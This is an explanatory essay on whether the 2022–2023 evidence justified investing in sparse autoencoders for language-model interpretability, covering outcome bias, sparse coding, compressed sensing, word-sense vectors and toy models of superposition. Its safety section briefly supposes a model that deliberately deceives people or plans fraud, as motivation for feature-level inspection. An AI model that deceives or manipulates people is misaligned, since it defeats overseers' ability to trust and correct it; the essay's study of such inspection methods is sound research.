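# The evidence for betting on sparse autoencoders in 2022 and 2023, and how it compares with later results

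## The idea, the terms, and the evidence before September 2022

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. The aim is to turn long lists of seemingly meaningless numbers into a short list of components that a person can name. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network arrives at its outputs. It is a simple form of sparse dictionary learning, which neuroscientists and engineers have used since the 1990s. In 2022 and 2023 several interpretability teams began to put people and computing time into sparse autoencoders for language models. In 2025 several studies found that linear classifiers trained on labelled examples, a much simpler tool, did better on practical tasks.

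How good was the case for investing in sparse autoencoders, given what researchers had published by 31 December 2023? Anyone who knows the later results will find it hard to judge that case fairly.

### Judging a bet by its odds

Psychologists call this difficulty outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision maker knew at the time. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania 15 short medical cases and asked them to rate each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Students rated the decision 0.85 on average when they read that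 the operation succeeded. The same students rated it −0.05 when they read that the man died, although the risk was 8% in both versions. Across all the matched cases, ratings were 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good. Baron and Hershey also asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no but still showed the bias.

The original experiment had only twenty students, and each saw both versions of every case, so many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, ran the experiment again with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The effect was larger, at 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original.

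Outcomes do carry some information. Baron and Hershey allow that a judge who cannot tell what the decision maker knew may treat a bad result as a hint that the odds were poor, and that someone who faces a run of similar decisions can learn the odds from the results. The studies of 2025 are therefore a good reason to change one's mind about funding sparse autoencoders today. They matter much less for judging the choice people made in 2023, because most of the evidence those people had is in print and anyone can read it directly. That choice is harder to judge than the bypass case, which gave a figure of 8%. Nobody published such a figure for sparse autoencoders, so one has to estimate the odds from the papers.

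The decision theorist Ward Edwards, whom Baron and Hershey quote, wrote that "a decision is therefore a bet", to be judged by the stakes as well as the odds. The people who bet on sparse autoencoders had very different stakes. In a small exploratory bet, a few researchers spend some months finding out whether a method works. This needs a fair chance of success and an experiment that would teach something even if it failed. In a field-wide commitment, a large share of interpretability researchers spend years on one method while other methods go without. This calls for evidence that the method works on real models and beats alternatives that take fewer resources. Suppose success has one chance in ten and would be worth fifty researcher-years of other work. The expected value is then five researcher-years, so the same evidence justifies spending two researcher-years on the method but not twenty.

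### Activations, neurons and features

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, each token has a vector, or list of numbers. BERT-base, a Google model from 2018, uses 768 numbers per token. These numbers are activations, which change with the input, whereas the network's weights stay fixed after training. Each layer of the transformer computes a correction from this vector and adds it to the vector. The running total is called the residual stream. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately. The MLP's hidden units are its neurons, each of which outputs a single number.

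An obvious way to study such a network is to take one neuron at a time and collect the texts that make it respond most strongly. Sometimes these texts have something in common and researchers can label the neuron, but often they don't. A neuron that responds to a single thing is called monosemantic, and one that responds to several unrelated things, such as legal citations and recipes, is called polysemantic. This method suits the residual stream even less, because the stream has coordinates but no neurons, and Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) remark in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that there is little reason to expect meaningful properties to line up with those coordinates.

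Interpretability researchers therefore look for directions in the space of a network's activations. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French, and researchers usually assume that it corresponds to one of these directions. The further an activation vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions. If a network stores more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, and a single neuron will respond partly to several features. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and the experiments that made it a serious hypothesis appeared in September 2022.

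The standard tool for finding one particular direction is the linear probe. Researchers collect activations from texts that contain a concept and from texts that do not, label them, and fit a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight, adds up the results, and checks whether the total passes a threshold. A probe takes little compute to train, but it can only confirm that a model has learned a structure the researcher already had in mind. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) made this criticism of the probing literature of the time in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*. Dictionary learning needs neither labels nor a list of concepts chosen in advance, and much of the case for sparse autoencoders rests on that difference. The difference matters less on downstream tasks, which can be stated and scored without mentioning interpretability, such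 as detecting harmful requests, because somebody has usually named the relevant concept already.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The starting assumption is that each activation vector x is a weighted sum of a few vectors out of a large set:

x = a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + a₃g₃ + …

where nearly all of the weights a are zero for any given x. The g's are the ground-truth features. In synthetic data the experimenter chose them and knows them. In a real model nobody does, and nobody knows whether they exist. Sparse dictionary learning is the search for a set of directions (the dictionary) that makes such sums possible for all the data at once.

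A sparse autoencoder does this with one hidden layer. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues used, the three equations are:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

In the first equation, the encoder, M is a matrix with one row for each dictionary entry, b is a list of biases, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The hidden units in c are the latents. The 2023 papers also call them "features", but it is better to keep the two words separate because the dispute is over whether a latent matches a feature of the network. The second equation, the decoder, multiplies each latent's direction by its activation and adds up the results to give x̂, a copy of the original vector. The reconstruction error is the difference between the copy and the original. The loss is the quantity that training minimizes. Its first term is the squared reconstruction error. Its second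 term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' activations times a constant α, so a solution with many active latents has a higher penalty. Cunningham and colleagues kept every row of M at length 1, since otherwise training could lower the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller. Other versions give the decoder its own matrix. The hidden layer is normally wider than the input, for example 1,024 latents for activations of 512 numbers.

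In a simple example, each activation has two numbers and there are three latents. Their directions are f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.6, 0.8) and f₃ = (−0.6, −0.8), all of length 1. Every bias is −0.1, and α is 0.2. The input contains only f₁, at strength 2, so x = (2, 0).

- Encoding: the products of x with the three directions are 2, −1.2 and −1.2. Adding the biases gives 1.9, −1.3 and −1.3, and ReLU turns this into c = (1.9, 0, 0).
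- Decoding: 1.9 × f₁ gives x̂ = (1.9, 0).
- Loss: the squared error is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.2 × 1.9 = 0.38, which makes 0.39.

The encoder has activated the right latent, and ReLU has removed the spurious responses of the other two. The copy is slightly too weak. A bias of zero would make it perfect but raise the loss to 0.40, so training leads to the weaker copy. This side effect is called shrinkage.

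If f₁ and f₂ are both present at strength 1, then x = (0.4, 0.8). The products are 0.4, 0.4 and −0.88, and the encoder returns (0.3, 0.3, 0). The right two latents are active, but at less than a third of their proper strength, because f₁ and f₂ point in partly opposite directions and each cancels some of the other. The decoded vector is (0.12, 0.24), a poor copy of x. Three directions in two dimensions can't all be nearly perpendicular. In 768 dimensions there is room for thousands that are, and they interfere little with each other as long as only a few are active at once.

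### Sparse codes for images

In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field used almost the same loss as the one above to test whether sparse coding of natural scenes could explain the behaviour of simple cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals. Each of these cells responds to an edge or bar at a particular place, orientation and scale. Olshausen and Field wrote each image patch as a weighted sum of basis functions (small image patterns, the equivalent of dictionary directions) and minimised the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the weights. They tried three penalties, including the absolute value used in today's L1 term, and all three led to similar results.

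Before turning to photographs, they tested the method on artificial images built from known parts. The parts were single pixels in one set, gratings in another, and overlapping patterns that were not perpendicular to each other in a third. The algorithm recovered the parts in each case. This is the earliest version of a test that was important in 2022 and 2023, in which experimenters check whether a method recovers the ground-truth features of data they made themselves.

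Olshausen and Field then trained 192 basis functions on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest. The great majority were localised, oriented patterns of a particular scale. Principal component analysis, the standard method of the day, produces patterns that spread over the whole patch and mostly do not resemble anything in the visual cortex. The learned functions had an average bandwidth of 1.1 octaves and a length-to-width ratio of 1.3, compared with about 1.5 octaves and a ratio of about 2 in recordings from real cells. Olshausen and Field called this reasonably similar, which seems fair. They also listed what the method left unexplained, including the cells' preference for a direction of motion and the strongly nonlinear responses at later stages of vision.

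The result is persuasive because physiologists had already measured the cells by other means. There is no such independent record of what a language model's features should look like.

The 1996 dictionary had fewer functions (192) than pixels (256). Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, studied dictionaries with more elements than the input has effective dimensions, which is the case that matters for superposition. Such a dictionary allows many different codes for the same input. In the small example above, f₂ + f₃ + 1.2f₁ equals zero, so the weights (1, 1, 0) and (2.2, 2, 1) describe the same vector. Sparsity selects among these codes by using only the elements that an input needs. Lewicki and Sejnowski, in *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding* (1997), reached a similar solution from probability theory, using a prior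 assumption about the weights to choose among the possible codes.

By 2011 sparse autoencoders were a common tool for learning image features without labels. In *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Coates, Lee and Ng (2011) compared them with other off-the-shelf algorithms on benchmarks such as CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled pictures. They concluded that simple factors such as the number of hidden units may matter more for performance than the choice of algorithm. This gave people who later studied wide dictionaries for language models a reason to ask for a control of the same width.

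### What compressed sensing guarantees

Sparse codes also had a mathematical theory behind them. Compressed sensing, which Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao, David Donoho and others developed in the 2000s, deals with the equation x = Da, where the matrix D has more columns than rows. There are more unknowns than equations, so x alone does not determine the vector a. But a can be recovered if at most k of its entries are nonzero and every set of 2k columns of D is linearly independent. If two such vectors gave the same x, their difference would have at most 2k nonzero entries, and D would map it to zero. Because the columns are linearly independent, the difference must be zero, so the two vectors are the same.

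A condition that one can check more easily uses the largest overlap μ between any two columns, measured as the absolute value of their product when both have length 1. Uniqueness holds whenever

k < (1 + 1/μ) / 2

and under the same condition one can find the solution efficiently, by choosing the a with the smallest L1 sum among those that fit. Small amounts of noise then cause only small errors, under somewhat stricter conditions. In the two-dimensional example μ is 0.6 and the bound is about 1.33, which covers one active feature and fails for two. The failure is real: the weights (−0.2, 0, −1) also produce (0.4, 0.8), with a smaller L1 sum than the true (1, 1, 0), and only a ban on negative weights excludes them. Higher dimensions help, though the bound stays very cautious. For 1,024 random directions in 512 dimensions the largest overlap is around 0.2, which guarantees recovery of just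 two active features. Sharper theorems for random matrices are far more generous. They need a number of dimensions that grows roughly as k times the logarithm of h/k, where h is the number of features, so that a space can hold many more features than it has dimensions as long as few are active together.

These results were encouraging for someone thinking about language models in 2022, but they left several gaps. The theorems assume D is known, whereas an interpretability researcher has to learn it. Learning a dictionary is harder, and the known guarantees for it require more: enough data, features that overlap little, and features that occur in sufficiently varied combinations. If f₁ and f₂ always occurred together in equal amounts, no algorithm could tell from the activations that there were two features, and the L1 penalty would favour a single merged direction, which needs a weight of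 0.89 compared with a total of 2 for the separate pair.

The classical methods solve a small optimisation problem for every input. A sparse autoencoder instead uses one matrix multiplication and a ReLU, which is much faster but can get the amounts wrong even when the dictionary is right, as the poor copy of (0.4, 0.8) shows. No theorem could show whether a language model's activations are sparse sums in the first place. Cunningham and colleagues wrote in 2023 that an L1 penalty can recover the features that generated the data, citing a 2022 textbook by John Wright and Yi Ma for the theory. The claim is correct if "can" means "can when all of these conditions hold".

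### Word vectors as sums of senses

Whether language is sparse in this way is a question about data, and the first good evidence came from word vectors. Before transformers, language software commonly gave each word one fixed vector, computed from the words that tend to occur near it. That raises a puzzle for a word like "tie", which can be a piece of clothing, a drawn match or a physical act. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argued that the vector for such a word is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors that its separate senses would have had. (The journal version followed in 2018.)

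They proved this for an idealised model of text, in which a topic vector drifts slowly and a word is more probable the better its vector lines up with the current topic. The weights in the sum are the frequencies of the senses. If "tie" meant clothing in 60% of its uses and a drawn match in the rest, its vector would approach 0.6 times the clothing vector plus 0.4 times the drawn-match vector.

One of their tests is close to ideal because the right answer was known. They picked pairs of unrelated words, replaced both words in each pair with one invented word throughout a Wikipedia corpus, computed a vector for the invented word, and compared it with the sum that the theorem predicts. With GloVe, a widely used method for making word vectors, the cosine similarity between prediction and result was 0.91 for both 10 and 1,000 pairs (1 would be perfect agreement), but fell to 0.77 for 30,000 pairs.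 They also tested the underlying model of text by holding out a third of the words and predicting their vectors from the contexts where they occur. The similarity in this test was 0.94 to 0.96.

Knowing that the vector for "tie" is a sum of sense vectors isn't enough to identify them. Arora and colleagues point out that a single vector can be split into parts in infinitely many ways. They therefore decomposed all the word vectors together, using about 2,000 shared directions that they called atoms of discourse. An atom for clothing then has to fit "shoe" and "jacket" as well as "tie", which narrows the choice. The evidence for the atoms was that they looked sensible and that, on standard tests of finding word senses without labels, the method was competitive with earlier ones that gave each sense its own vector. This was more modest than the evidence that senses add, which could be checked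 against ground truth.

### Yun and colleagues apply a dictionary to BERT

A word has no fixed vector in a transformer, because its activations depend on the sentence and the layer. Yun and colleagues applied the idea to these activations in 2021. They learned a single dictionary for all 12 layers of BERT-base, reasoning that the residual stream's contents should persist because each layer adds to it. They alternated between solving the L1 problem iteratively for each input, with non-negative weights, and updating the dictionary, rather than using an autoencoder. They called the dictionary's directions transformer factors.

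Most of the evidence from Yun and colleagues consists of texts that activate a factor strongly. One factor responds to measurements with a conversion in brackets, such as "56 to 64 inches (140 to 160 cm)". Among its 200 strongest activations, none fitted that description in layers 4 and 6, 64.5% did in layer 8 and 95.5% did in layer 10. Hardly anyone would have thought of training a probe for this pattern, so it is a good example of what a method without labels can find. They gave such percentages for ten factors that they presented as typical. The percentages cover only the strongest activations, and a factor's weaker activations can be a mix of unrelated texts even when the strongest ones fit a single description. It is not known how the other factors in the dictionary would have scored.

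For another factor, which seemed to detect a run of adjectives, they wrote test sentences. The original text ("full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly songs") gave an activation of 9.5. Replacing the adjectives with other favourable ones gave 9.2, unfavourable ones gave 8.2, and neutral ones gave 6.2. An unrelated sentence gave 0. This is better evidence than a list of top examples, because the test could have contradicted the description. It also shows that "consecutive adjectives" was not quite the right description, because the activation of a factor that detected only grammar should hardly change when the adjectives are neutral.

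In their only test against labels, Yun and colleagues examined a factor that appeared to respond to "left" as a verb ("he left the city") but not as the opposite of "right". On a corpus with hand-marked parts of speech, a classifier given only this factor's activation in layer 4 reached an F1 score of 96.5 (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found). A version of BERT fine-tuned to tag parts of speech scored 96.3, and an older tagger scored 94.1. Yun and colleagues found it "quite fascinating" that a single factor from an unsupervised dictionary could match systems trained for the task.

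The result is impressive but narrower than it looks. Yun and colleagues tested only one word, "left", and chose the factor after seeing that it responded to that word. Their classifier had to learn only one distinction, while the two taggers had learned to tag parts of speech in general. The test lacks the most informative comparison, a linear probe trained on the same examples using all 768 activations of the same layer. If that probe had also scored 96 or 97, the test would have shown that BERT separates the two uses of the word, but little about any advantage of the dictionary. Yun and colleagues also did not change a factor's activation to see whether BERT's output changed, so their evidence is about what the factors respond to, not whether the model uses them.

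### The odds in August 2022

An interpretability researcher who knew this literature in August 2022 could be fairly confident that sparse coding would find at least some directions in a transformer that people could name. Yun and colleagues had trained their dictionary in about two days on a single Nvidia 1080 Ti, a graphics card made for video games, so finding out more required little compute. Even a modest chance of finding a general method for reading activations therefore justified a few months of a researcher's time, and it is a little surprising that so few people had tried.

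There was little evidence for predictions beyond that. Nobody had measured how much of a transformer's computation the nameable directions accounted for, or tested whether a dictionary for a much larger model would be as readable as one for BERT. Existing results also gave no reason to expect latents to outperform a probe on a concept for which labels exist. The closest thing to a head-to-head comparison on a scored task was the word-sense tests by Arora and colleagues, which ended roughly in a tie. The evidence did not yet justify moving half a research department to dictionary learning.

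A more basic uncertainty was also whether networks represent more features than they have dimensions. A dictionary with many more entries than dimensions makes sense only if they do, but the loss function will produce a sparse code for the activations whether or not they do. Polysemantic neurons suggested that they do, but in August 2022 researchers still had no network in which they could observe this and identify the conditions under which it happens.

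## September 2022: toy models show that networks can store more features than dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, published on 14 September 2022, Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic and Harvard trained very small networks on artificial data generated from features they had chosen. The networks had too few dimensions to give every feature its own. Depending on the data, they either dropped the surplus features or stored them in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. The paper also argued that a complete list of a model's features would help with AI safety, and it named dictionary learning as one of three ways to get such a list.

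### The data and the two networks

Each input is a vector x of n numbers, and each number is one feature. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Its density, 1 − S, is the share of inputs in which it is active. In the basic experiments the features are independent of each other. Each feature also has an importance Iᵢ, which sets how heavily errors on it count. These choices reflect the assumptions that most features in real data are rare, that there are more features than a network has neurons, and that some features matter more than others. Rarity is plausible for text because most tokens, to use the paper's example, don't refer to Martin Luther King.

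The network has to squeeze the n features into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then rebuild them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

loss = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)², summed over features and inputs

Column i of the matrix W is the direction in which the network stores feature i. A column length near 1 means the network represents the feature, and a length near 0 means the network has dropped it. For comparison, Elhage and colleagues also trained a linear version of the network, identical except that it has no ReLU.

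These equations resemble those of a sparse autoencoder run in reverse, since the toy network compresses a long sparse vector into a short one. Its loss has no sparsity penalty and no term that rewards overlapping directions, so any overlap appears because it helps with the task.

The first runs had 20 features and 5 dimensions, and each feature was 70% as important as the one before it. The linear network stored only the five most important features, at right angles to each other, however sparse the data were. The ReLU network did the same when all features were active all the time. As the features became rarer, it began to store more than five. At first it stored the extra features in pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions, while the most important features still had dimensions to themselves. At high sparsity, all the features overlapped. Runs with 80 features and 20 dimensions gave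 similar results.

### The smallest case, worked in full

The smallest network with this choice has two features and one dimension. Elhage and colleagues put its losses in a separate notebook. The following arithmetic is not from the paper but uses the same set-up, in which two equally important features are each active with probability p.

One option is to store both features as an opposed pair, with weights 1 and −1 and no bias. The hidden number is then h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only the first feature is active, at 0.8, the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which match the inputs. If both are active, at 0.8 and 0.3, the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so each is too low by 0.3, the smaller of the two values. The smaller of two uniform values has an average square of 1/6. Both errors occur only when both features are active, which has probability p², so the expected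 loss is p² × 2 × 1/6 = p²/3.

The other option is to represent only one feature, which the network then reconstructs perfectly. For the second feature, the best output is a constant, so the network sets the bias to the feature's mean, p/2. The loss is then the feature's variance, which is its average square, p/3, minus the square of its mean, p²/4, or p/3 − p²/4.

| Probability that a feature is active | Opposed pair | Keep one, predict the other's mean |
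|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0033 | 0.0308 |
| 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.1042 |
| 1 | 0.3333 | 0.0833 |

The pair has a lower loss than the alternative whenever p is below 4/7, or about 0.57. At p = 0.1 its loss is about a ninth as large, because both features are active in only one input in a hundred. At p = 1 the features interfere on every input, and the pair's loss is four times as large.

The ReLU reduces the interference between the two features. If the first feature is active alone, the second output receives −0.8, which the ReLU turns into zero. A linear network would output the −0.8. With the same weights and the best possible biases, its loss would be 2(p/3 − p²/4), which is twice the loss from keeping one feature, for every p. In larger networks, some features have partly aligned directions, which produces small positive errors that the ReLU doesn't remove. A negative bias can push these errors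 below zero so that the ReLU removes them too, but it also weakens the true signals.

The threshold depends on the features' importance. If the second feature has importance I ≤ 1, storing both features as a pair gives a loss of (1 + I)p²/6, and dropping the second gives a loss of I(p/3 − p²/4). The pair has the lower loss when p is below 4I/(2 + 5I). When the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, the threshold falls from 0.57 to 0.16. A network should therefore drop unimportant features unless they are rare enough to cause almost no interference.

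Elhage and colleagues found this pattern in trained networks. They varied the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 and the density from 1 to 0.01, trained ten networks for each combination, and recorded whether the network ignored the feature, gave it the whole dimension, or stored it in superposition. The three outcomes occupied separate regions of the diagram, with fairly sharp boundaries. In the theoretical version, the boundary is where two loss curves cross, so the best arrangement changes abruptly there. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change. They considered it important because it suggested that every network might have some range of conditions in which superposition disappears entirely.

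Tom McGrath of DeepMind, in a comment published alongside the paper, solved the two-feature case exactly for networks without biases. He found that the best weights can differ somewhat from 1 and −1, so 4/7 is the crossover between two fixed solutions, not the exact point where a trained network switches. He found another solution when both features are important and often active, with both weights near 0.71. The network then stores a blend of the two features and cannot distinguish them. By the same arithmetic as above, when the features are equally important, the blend has a loss of p/3 − p²/4, compared with p/3 for keeping one feature without a bias to supply the other's mean.

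*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), a follow-up from the AI safety group Redwood Research, explains the boundaries in terms of marginal benefit. A feature's capacity is its share of the available dimensions, and its marginal benefit is how much a little more capacity would lower the loss. A feature gets no capacity if its marginal benefit is always too small, and a full dimension if its marginal benefit is always larger than that of other features. Features between these extremes divide the space so that their marginal benefits are equal. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood also reported that the phase diagram looked quite different with other activation functions. Many language models use smoother functions than ReLU, so the numerical thresholds from the toy networks probably don't carry over to them.

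### Polygons and merged features

When all features are equally important and equally rare, the overlapping directions form regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions and measured what fraction of a dimension each feature had to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. A feature with its own dimension scores 1, and each member of an opposed pair scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The scores clustered at a few values: 3/4 for features arranged as a tetrahedron, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for opposed pairs, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for square antiprisms. Several of these arrangements also solve the Thomson problem, in which electrical charges that repel each other spread out over a sphere. Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that the geometry was partly specific to their toy model.

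The experiments with correlated features in "Toy Models of Superposition" are more relevant to sparse autoencoders, since features of real text are surely correlated. These experiments used six features in three pairs. The two features in a pair were always active together, but at independent strengths. When features were active in 5% of inputs or fewer, the network kept all six directions, with the two from each pair side by side. When they were active in 5% to 15% of inputs, one pair merged into a single direction, and above about 25% all three pairs did. For a merged pair, the network stored only the sum of the two features, so the difference between them was lost.

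Once a network has merged two features in this way, no later analysis of it can recover them separately, even though their strengths vary independently in the data. The network's features then differ from the data's features, and a researcher looking for the data's features may only be able to find the network's.

### Computing with overlapping features

A network that only stored features in superposition and unpacked them before use would be easier to study than one that computed with them while they overlapped. To see whether the latter is possible, Elhage and colleagues trained networks to output the absolute value of each feature. Active features now took values between −1 and 1, and the hidden layer had a ReLU of its own, so its units were proper neurons:

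h = ReLU(W₁x)

y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

A pair of neurons can compute one absolute value exactly, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Networks with 3 features and 6 neurons learned this solution. The main experiment had 100 features but only 40 neurons, enough to compute the absolute values of 20 features exactly. At densities of 1 and 0.3, every neuron was monosemantic. At 0.1, a few neurons responded to more than one feature. At 0.01, a larger group was highly polysemantic while others were monosemantic, and at 0.001 all were highly polysemantic. The networks still computed useful approximations of the absolute values.

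The networks learned a trick for handling two features with one neuron. For example, a neuron takes in feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −½, and sends its output to A with weight ½ and to B with weight 2. If A = 1 and B = 0, the neuron's value is 2. A's output gets 1, which is correct, but B's gets 4 when it should get 0. If A = 0 and B = −1, the neuron's value is ½. B's output gets the correct value of 1, and A's gets only ¼. Nearly all the interference falls on B, so a second neuron strongly suppresses B's output whenever A is active, and the final ReLU sets the negative result to zero.

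This result is the most surprising in the paper and the hardest to interpret. Elhage and colleagues note that the loss cannot be used to measure how much computation superposition adds, because making the features sparser also changes the task. They leave open whether absolute value is typical of the computations that networks can do in superposition. It is a convenient case because each output depends on only one input feature.

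In the intermediate range, many neurons had a large weight for one "primary" feature and small weights for several others. The strongest activations of such a neuron all come from the primary feature, while its weaker activations come from a mixture of features. Researchers had seen the same pattern in language models, where neurons that appear to respond to only one thing in their top examples also respond to other things at lower strengths.

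### Why a list of all features would help with safety

Elhage and colleagues wanted to show that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. Testing the model's behaviour cannot establish this, because no one can test every input. They proposed identifying every feature in the network, which would let researchers make claims about all of its parts, including those nobody had thought to look for. This is the paper's strongest argument for a method that needs no labels, because researchers can train a probe only for a danger they have already identified.

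The list would also give access to the network's computations. If features correspond to neurons, listing the neurons lists the features. Otherwise, a researcher who knows the features' directions can, with high probability, use compressed sensing to expand the activations into those of an imaginary larger network with one neuron per feature. Elhage and colleagues therefore call any method that can list all the features a "solution to superposition".

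They hoped to show, for example, that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits, which are connected groups of features that carry out particular computations. They did not claim that a model would be safe if it had no "deception" feature at all, since a model that understands the world needs some representation of deception, just as a novelist does. Showing that a circuit doesn't involve deception requires a good account of the connections between features as well as a list of them. In July 2025, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) still described interference between features as a central obstacle, because it also affects the weights that connect them. This makes it hard to move from explaining single examples to describing the model as a whole.

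Other critics object to the goal of checking every feature. The essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* traces this goal back to *Toy Models of Superposition* and doubts that it is a good one if the strongest version of the idea that networks consist of features is false. A textbook chapter, *Critiques of Interpretability*, argues that danger often comes from high-level behaviour and not from any single feature. For example, a model could plan a fraud using only features for money, people and dates. Both objections are serious, and a sceptic could have made them in 2022 because neither depends on later experiments. They are weaker against the more modest hope that an incomplete list of features would sometimes reveal something unexpected.

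### Three ways to resolve superposition

The first proposal was to train models that have no superposition. In the toy networks this was easy: an L1 penalty on the hidden activations removed it, at the cost of a higher loss. The cost in a language model could be large. Language models know about people whose names appear in fewer than one in a million tokens, and a model that gave each such feature its own neuron would need far more neurons for the same performance. Elhage and colleagues saw a possible way out in mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their neurons for each token and can therefore afford to have more of them. They were unsure how far engineers could push this. (Anthropic had given up on the architectural route by October 2023.)

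The second was to leave the model alone and find the feature directions afterwards, by sparse coding. This is the strategy that led to sparse autoencoders, and it has the advantage that the model loses no performance. Elhage and colleagues foresaw four difficulties:

- Nobody knows how many features to look for. In a monosemantic model one can simply count neurons.
- The features would be "virtual neurons", one step removed from the neurons and attention heads of which the network actually consists.
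- The computation would be enormous. For a large model the data might be a matrix of millions of neurons by billions of tokens, and the dictionary might need to be a thousand or more times larger than the layer.
- Training no longer helps. When a network learns to avoid superposition, interference between features pushes it in the right direction. A method applied afterwards has to cope with whatever superposition the network already has.

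Elhage and colleagues used compressed sensing to derive a lower bound on the number of dimensions needed in their toy set-up. The bound is a constant times −n(1 − S)log(1 − S), where n is the number of features and 1 − S is the fraction of inputs in which each feature is active. The constant is unknown, but setting it to 1 and using natural logarithms gives a maximum of about 4 features per dimension when each is active in a tenth of inputs, about 145 when each is active in one in a thousand, and about 72,000 when each is active in one in a million. A real network may store far fewer. The dictionary size needed therefore depends strongly on how rare the features are, which nobody had measured in a language model.

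The third proposal was a hybrid, in which one trains a model with less superposition, or with an architecture that makes decoding easier, and then looks for the directions. Elhage and colleagues argued that a small reduction in superposition should barely increase the loss, because training settles at the amount where small changes in either direction have almost no effect on it. They didn't list difficulties specific to the hybrid, which would presumably face milder forms of those facing the other two proposals.

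Elhage and colleagues thought that all three approaches would work on the toy networks but began to look "very difficult" for large language models. The original September 2022 text described sparse coding as a relatively standard problem, but it didn't predict success or recommend betting on sparse autoencoders in particular. The passage on their web page saying that the situation "seems quite optimistic" was added later, after a sparse autoencoder had recovered known features from synthetic data.

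### Replications and a rival route

The basic results are about as well established as any in this field. Besides Sachan and McGrath, Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reproduced several of the main plots from an early draft, without using the original code, and called the results "surprisingly easy to replicate". These replications are good evidence that the findings didn't come from a bug. The enthusiasm in the researchers' comments is weak evidence of what the wider field thought, because Elhage and colleagues had invited the comments from people they had already discussed the work with. Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student at Tübingen, later repeated the basic experiments and the ones on polysemantic neurons, with identical findings.

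In November 2022, avoiding superposition briefly looked like the better route. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer gave toy networks enough neurons to avoid polysemanticity, but polysemantic neurons still tended to appear. The networks became monosemantic when the neurons started with negative biases that shrank gradually during training, and in at least some conditions this didn't seem to reduce performance. If the biases shrank before the network had learned its features, as happened with very rare features, the network reached a more polysemantic solution. Shrinking the biases more slowly and training for longer fixed this.

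This finding weakens one step in the argument for superposition. The neurons in these networks became polysemantic because of how training went, not because there were too few neurons for each feature to have its own. The same could be true of polysemantic neurons in language models.

### From toy networks to language models

Elhage and colleagues built their data out of sparse features, most of them independent. Their experiments showed that networks with a ReLU and fewer dimensions than features use superposition on such data, which nobody had clearly demonstrated before September 2022. The experiments cannot show that text consists of such features, because the experimenters put the features into the data. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They expected superposition and the mix of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons to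 generalise, but had much less confidence that the geometry would.

Elhage and colleagues' evidence for superposition in real models was that their toy results agreed with four observations. Polysemantic neurons exist in many networks, and they often share a layer with neurons that respond to a single feature. In InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, they become more common in later layers, where features are plausibly rarer. They are also extremely common in the first MLP layer of language models, which may have to distinguish many rare meanings of the same token, such as "die" in English and in German. This agreement is encouraging, but researchers had made all four observations before anyone built the toy model, and nobody had measured the rarity that would explain the last two. The toy networks also became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples (inputs with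 tiny changes chosen to cause errors) as superposition formed. This suggested that networks hardened against such attacks should have less superposition, which researchers could still test. Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much of real networks' vulnerability comes from superposition.

Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores two features along the diagonals, at right angles to each other. Both neurons respond to both features, but there are only as many features as dimensions, so a dictionary with two entries would describe the layer completely. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in their discussion of neuroscience. Polysemantic neurons alone therefore do not show that a layer needs a dictionary many times wider than itself.

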